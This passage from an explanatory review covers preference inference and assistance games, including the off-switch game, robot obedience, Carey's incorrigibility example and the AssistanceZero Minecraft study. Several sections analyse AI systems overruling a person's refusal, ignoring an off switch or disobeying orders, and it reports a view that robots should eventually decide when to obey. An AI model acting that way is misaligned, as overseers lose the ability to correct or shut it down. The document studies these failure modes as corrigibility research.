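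In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 young adults arrange a news feed for an invented person, to try to reduce the pressure to look good. Participants prioritised qualities such as accuracy and diversity, but people may recommend things to others that they wouldn't read themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap between words and behaviour is, because the researchers excluded the four volunteers who didn't have one.

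A stronger test of stated preferences is whether people act on them when doing so becomes easy. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, ran a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users. At the start, participants followed news pages that were more partisan and less reliable, on average, than they said they wanted. The researchers gave one group a simple menu for following and unfollowing pages, with no new information about the pages, and 71% of them followed or unfollowed at least one. The menu moved people's selections closer to their stated preferences. Information about reliability had no detectable effect on people who didn't get the menu.

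The changes were still in place four weeks later, and people who had used the menu reported more trust in the news they saw on Facebook and more satisfaction with it. Among participants whose browsing the researchers could track, following a page through the menu more than doubled the chance of visiting it over the next month.

To test whether participants were trying to please the researchers, Braghieri and colleagues had another group withdraw the researchers' access to their list of pages before using a menu that also included reliability information. The researchers asked for access again only at the end. The effects were similar in a group that had the same menu and information but whose choices the researchers could see. This makes it unlikely that people were trying to please the researchers, though they may still have been trying to match their own idea of a well-informed person.

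### Which choices count

When what people do conflicts with what they say they want, even complete records of both can't determine which an assistant should follow. Choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the data, as it did for the person on the stairs. The two-selves model gives priority to the reflective self's preferences by assumption. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they acknowledge that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

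An older tradition in economics starts from behaviour. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what people buy, without assumptions about satisfaction. Someone who buys A when they could have afforded B reveals a preference for A. The consistency test in the experiment with 25 budgets uses this reasoning. Economists often go further and assume that people are better off with what they choose, which would imply that the pantry's owner wanted the Doritos.

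This approach prevents experts from dismissing other people's tastes as mistakes, and it lets researchers put a value on a platform's services. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues that estimated consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Personalised rankings produced substantial gains over showing everyone the bestsellers, though some people gained much more than others. If temptation drove some of the purchases, the estimate would count giving in to it as a benefit.

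Revealed preference also gives no clear answer when people choose differently in different circumstances. The pantry's owner chose small bags in the shop but ate from large ones at home. In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed counting one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. The circumstances include the time of day or the order of items on a screen, which may affect the choice but aren't part of the options.

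Suppose the owner always picks fresh bread over stale bread, whether ordering for next week or hungry in the kitchen. The criterion then ranks fresh bread higher. If the owner picks carrots over Doritos for next week but Doritos over carrots when hungry, the criterion ranks neither above the other. The two-selves model would rank the carrots higher, while a pantry that recorded only the choices made in the kitchen would rank the Doritos higher.

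Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If the owner ate the Doritos because somebody had put them in the wrong packet, that choice wouldn't count. Hunger alone isn't evidence of a misunderstanding, so an analyst who ignored every choice the owner made while hungry would be assuming that the owner's calmer preferences are the right ones.

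The same difficulty arises with Facebook pages. Braghieri and colleagues' participants had kept following some pages until a menu prompted them to stop. If keeping a page counts as choosing it, their choices conflict, and the criterion can't rank the old selection against the new one. An analyst could set aside the earlier behaviour on the grounds that people had built up their lists passively and held inaccurate beliefs about which pages were reliable. Survey answers are harder to fit in, because a person who says they want fewer angry posts hasn't chosen between two feeds.

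Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves two options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict, so it is least useful for tempting content, where choices vary most with the circumstances. Observing choices in new circumstances can add conflicts but never removes them, so a platform with a very large record may be left with few clear rankings unless it finds grounds to exclude some choices.

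Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe a similar dilemma in policy. Leaving people alone respects their differences but does little about their mistakes. Nudging everyone the same way corrects mistakes, but only by assuming what is good for all of them. They propose using algorithms as thought partners that help each person work out what they want on reflection. The pantry could ask its owner on Sunday afternoon how many bags of Doritos to order, but the owner might give a different answer on Friday night, and the pantry would need a rule for which one to follow.

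## Assistants that act on inferred preferences

A pantry that asks its owner how many bags to order partly influences the behaviour it observes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the assistance game for such situations. The person and the assistant share the reward R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state, a the person's action, b the assistant's action and θ what the person wants, which only the person knows. The assistant starts with a prior over θ and updates it as the person acts.

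The assistant's task throughout is to earn reward for the person, not to adopt the person's reward as its own. A machine that did adopt it, after watching someone get coffee every morning, would try to get coffee for itself.

Sharing a reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the assistant at first treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. An assistant that expected people to work this way would learn only that θ is below 0.5, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their items are worth 0.02 less, but the assistant infers that paperclips and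 staples are worth the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

People who know that an assistant is learning from them have good reason not to act as standard IRL assumes, by choosing whatever earns the most reward. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that demonstrations chosen to teach led to less regret than demonstrations that earned the most reward.

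An assistant that assumes a person acts as if alone can become impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, X or Y. At one point, the person's next block must go at the side if they want X, but can go at the side or on top if they want Y. Suppose the robot makes this assumption and starts with a probability of 30% for X. A block on top rules out X. A block at the side raises the probability of X to only 46%, because somebody who wanted Y would also put it there half the time. The robot builds Y in both cases, so a person who wants X can't get it.

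The robot could instead assume that the person is trying to communicate. Someone who wanted Y would then put the block on top, because that placement is unambiguous, so the robot can infer X from a block at the side. The person can then get either shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in a class of games where each goal has an action that distinguishes it from the others.

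This reading can also be wrong, since a person who wants Y and isn't thinking about the robot may still put the block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this worry, but reply that people keep more control with such a robot because it responds more to what they do, even when its model of them is inaccurate. Somebody who gets X by mistake can learn to put the block on top next time, whereas a person who wants X from the other robot has no better move to learn.

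### Why uncertainty is a reason to ask

Suppose an assistant finds a traveller an earlier flight home. Changing the booking is worth 10 if the earlier flight suits the traveller and −20 if they had a reason to stay. Leaving the booking alone is worth 0. If the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the earlier flight suits them, changing the booking without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the assistant asks first and the traveller always answers correctly, it changes the booking only when the earlier flight suits them, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

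The flight example has the same structure as the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person switch it off. They prove that the robot never loses by letting a fully rational person decide, and gains if it thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot defers because the person's decision carries information about what the person wants, not because it has a separate instinct to obey.

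Real people sometimes answer wrongly, which weakens the case for asking. The table shows how accurate the person in the flight example must be for asking to be worthwhile:

| Assistant's probability that the change is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking if the answer is always right | Asking is better if the person is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 54% of the time |
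| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 90% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

An assistant that is 95% sure a flight change is good may even overrule the person's refusal. If the person is right 90% of the time and says no, the probability that the change is good falls to 68%. The expected value of changing the flight is then still slightly above 0, so the assistant has no reason to accept the refusal. An assistant that started out 70% sure would accept it.

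Overruling people can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But by the same reasoning, an overconfident assistant will ignore adults too. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates a person's reward from a preference the person first communicates. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only when it is uncertain about what the person wants.

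### When the assistant's model leaves out the truth

Uncertainty helps only if the possibilities the assistant considers include the true one. Suppose the traveller wants to stay for a friend's birthday, but the assistant's model of travellers includes only price, journey time and hour of arrival. If the earlier flight is better on all three, the assistant will treat a refusal to take it as a mistake.

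*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates people giving orders to a robot, which infers what they want from the orders and decides whether to follow each one. If the robot has the right model of how a person makes mistakes, it gets more reward by acting on the average of its posterior over the person's preferences than by always obeying. As it learns, the robot comes to follow only the best orders.

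However, when the robot's model lacks some of the features the person cares about, the robot obeys too little and can do worse than if it always obeyed. For example, a car's model might assume that a passenger's satisfaction either rises or falls steadily with speed. No setting of this model makes a medium speed best, so the car will never follow an order to drive at one. Extra, irrelevant features are much safer. They make the robot more obedient than the right model would, and it still eventually learns to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

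They also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each order on its own. If too many orders are unexplained, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others. However, it detects only orders that the model cannot explain, so it would miss a smoker who wants to quit but keeps ordering cigarettes.

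*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a system's reason to accept correction. In its example, a system chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action is worth 1. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the system scores the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

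The faulty system is still unsure about θ, but it prefers the risky action under either value, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its decision. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1. The average loss from these cases is 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in all the others, whatever orders they give. An off switch makes no difference if the system decides whether to respond to it, because the system scores being switched off as 0 and carrying on as 54.

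If programmers instead build the system so that a shutdown order always works, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it does anything else. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. It fails if the faulty system can avoid every situation in which the person could shut it down. Carey considers compensating the system for the reward it loses by shutting down. If the compensation is too large, the system shuts down even when it is working properly. Compensation that exactly matches the lost reward works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the system's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward.

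The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's reward are correct, so Carey's examples don't contradict it. He argues that people need an off switch most when some such assumption has failed. Relying on one small piece of code that engineers can verify would be safer than relying on an entire model of what people might want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a related proposal. It proves that, across a broad class of environments, maximising a single reward cannot meet all five of the standard criteria for accepting correction. It therefore gives the agent separate rewards in a strict order, so that the safety rewards limit its options before the task reward counts.

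### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games only on tiny problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. An assistant has to plan while unsure of both the goal and the person's next move, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person tries to build a particular house on a grid of 1,100 positions, each either empty or holding one of several kinds of block. The assistant can't see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct step towards the house and lose one for each wrong step.

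An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this game. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which helped a little. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then stop people from acting so that it could do the work itself.

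The AssistanceZero method separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to simulate courses of action and choose one. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person to play with it. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models. The table shows how well each kind predicted the real people's actions when they built alone, and how much of a house it built alone in ten minutes:

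| Model of the person | Log loss (lower is better) | Share of the house built |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained by planning ahead | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Assistants trained with either of the models in the first two rows did worst when Laidlaw and colleagues paired them with other simulated people. The models that combined imitation with planning seemed to produce the best assistants, although imitation alone predicted people's actions slightly better. The imitation-only model's small errors added up over a session, so it built much more slowly than people do. The assistant therefore needed a model that made progress about as fast as people do, but that model didn't have to be the true model of the person or the most accurate predictor.

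Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. They trained one on 10,000 simulated sessions to predict the person's next moves and to act when it was confident, much as programming tools complete a line of code. They trained the other further to copy a human expert who had helped in half of the recorded sessions. The simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone, 240 and 241 with the two imitators, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

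In one study, 16 people each built the same house several times, with different helpers in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied the expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it responded to corrections. When they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

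The comparison favours AssistanceZero in one respect, because the imitator had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated person as much as it needed. Being able to practise this way is also a practical advantage of the method, but the gap might be smaller with much more expert data. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on people's ratings, the method behind many chatbots, because a single step to the left or right is hard to judge in isolation.

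The task is less open-ended than the number of possible goals suggests. Every goal is an arrangement of blocks, and the assistant was told how blocks determine reward, so its model could describe any house the person had to build. Participants also received the plan for the house, so nobody was unsure what they wanted or likely to regret it. The study shows that an assistant can find one goal among a vast number of the same kind, but it doesn't test what happens when the person wants something the model can't describe.

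Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language-model assistants in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and would gain nothing by merely convincing the simulated user that it had succeeded. The simulated user could cause the same problem as in the Minecraft experiments, where a user model that planned too well produced a poor assistant.

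### Helping without inferring a reward

An assistant might avoid inferring the wrong objective by not inferring one at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, meaning how much their actions affect what happens next. Empowerment is measured by how much information the person's current action gives about the states they will later reach.

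The two rooms from earlier give a simple example if we consider only the person's next position. When the door is locked, the person ends up in room A whatever they do, so their action gives no information about their position. When the door is open, their position reveals which action they took. For somebody who stays 88% of the time, that gives about 0.53 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An empowering assistant would therefore unlock the door without needing to know why the person usually stays.

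One empowerment method estimates a person's influence from recorded behaviour, so it needs no model of how the person turns wishes into actions. It outperformed earlier empowerment methods on a grid with obstacles and also worked in the kitchen game Overcooked, which was too complex for some of them.

The theorem linking empowerment to reward needs stronger assumptions. It requires that people are Boltzmann-rational, that they can eventually reach any state, and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, empowerment then guarantees a minimum average reward for people. The average is taken over all the objectives a person might have, so the guarantee means little for any particular person. The person in room A, for example, gains nothing from the open door, because staying is best for them.

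People don't always want more influence. The owner of the smart pantry used to buy small bags to limit their snacking. An assistant that tried to widen the owner's options would have no reason to respect this choice, and might undo it. To know when people prefer fewer options, it would need some idea of what they want.

### Asking about what the person left unclear

People who teach a robot often focus on some parts of a task and neglect others. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee might steer carefully round a laptop but ignore how close the mug comes to another person. A robot using a standard method would infer that the person doesn't mind spilling coffee on people, and would waste its early questions correcting that mistake.

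*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on an earlier method that detects which features a person neglected in their demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model judges irrelevant have little effect on the reward. It then shows the person two ways of carrying the mug and asks which is better, choosing pairs that should reduce its uncertainty most. It can also name the feature it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on that.

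In simulations, discarding the misleading conclusions led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gap in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. The early questions matter most in practice because people won't answer many.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people, who each answered ten questions per task. The revised starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred rewards, and combining them helped more than using either alone. Participants found the questions easier to answer with an explanation. But the researchers had told participants the four objectives and told the robot which feature was unclear, so the study doesn't show how well the whole process works when the robot has to identify that feature itself.

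The explanations could also do harm if the robot kept using them. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance rose at first and then declined. People concentrated on a single feature, so they gave the robot no information about how to weigh it against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the questions as the robot learns. Even then, the robot can ask only about features on its list, so it can't discover an important feature that nobody included.

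### Inferences the person can edit

If an assistant puts its conclusions into words, the person can correct them directly. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from the problem that any two options differ in many ways. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, people assume that small classes influenced the choice and that alphabetical order did not. A standard preference model lacks this common sense and may attribute the choice to any difference that fits.

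Wojtowicz and colleagues got this common sense from a language model. They asked it for reasons somebody might choose each of two options, then had it condense the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. They then used a statistical model to infer each person's preferences along these dimensions from 20 choices.

They tested the method on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Using the named dimensions instead of ten random ones raised prediction accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Two further groups in each study also saw three of the model's inferences after every choice. One group could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change its strength, for example from "like" to "indifferent". The table shows the effect of adding these edits. The last two columns give people's average preference,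 on a six-point scale, for the summary of their tastes that used the edits. Positive numbers favour that summary.

| Kind of edit | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preference, dilemmas | Preference, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

For films, people clearly preferred the summaries based on which inferences they had kept or removed, although these edits did not improve the predictions (the small fall could easily be chance). People may have endorsed a flattering account of their tastes. Or the edits may have described lasting tastes that their choices didn't follow, since they were asked which film they would rather watch right now. An assistant judged by its predictions would ignore these edits and one judged by people's approval would use them, but the experiment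 can't show which would serve people better.

The method relies on the language model for common sense, so it also has the model's blind spots. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the dimensions may inherit the model's biases, and they did not compare them with an independent list. Someone who chose films that reminded them of their grandmother would have been able to reject the model's explanations but not to enter the right one. Users' edits helped less as the model saw more choices.

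### How much an assistant should infer

One position is that an assistant should infer only what the current task requires and keep checking with the person. This fits Christiano's view that inferring goals can work in narrow domains. The Minecraft study is the best evidence for it here, since the assistant often guessed wrong but people could correct it with little effort. In the coffee-carrying study, a few well-chosen questions could fill in what a demonstration left out. Neither assistant needed a complete account of what its user valued.

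This position depends on people being able to judge what the assistant shows them. Travellers usually know whether an earlier flight suits them, but few people could say whether a plan for a city's water supply will suit its residents in 30 years. If a traveller's answer were no better than a coin toss, asking in the flight example would be worth 0.5, less than the 1 from acting without asking. Checking is therefore least useful for decisions that people find hard to judge, which are also the ones where they most need help.

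The alternative is to infer a full objective that could guide decisions beyond human ability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by hoping for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by one of their co-authors, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that assistance games could be the core of a way to control superintelligent AI.

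Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that learns what each of several values means in a particular setting and how much weight different people give it. They tested it in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a city. The researchers supply the list of values in advance and assume that people combine them as a weighted sum. They write that they know of no proposal that addresses the problem of learning human values as a whole.

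None of the tests with real people directly supports the more ambitious position, because each had an objective that somebody could write down or a short list of features to choose from. Carey's example counts against relying on an inferred objective alone. An assistant that acts where people can't check the results needs an objective with no serious errors, and if the objective does have one, the assistant may have no reason to accept correction. An assistant that keeps checking with the person can fail in the same way if its model leaves out what the person cares about, unless its designers make it accept refusals regardless of what it has inferred.

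Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, since a robot with the right model of the person does better than one that always obeys. They would have robots err on the side of obedience until the models are better, so people will have to accept some mistakes that an assistant could have prevented.
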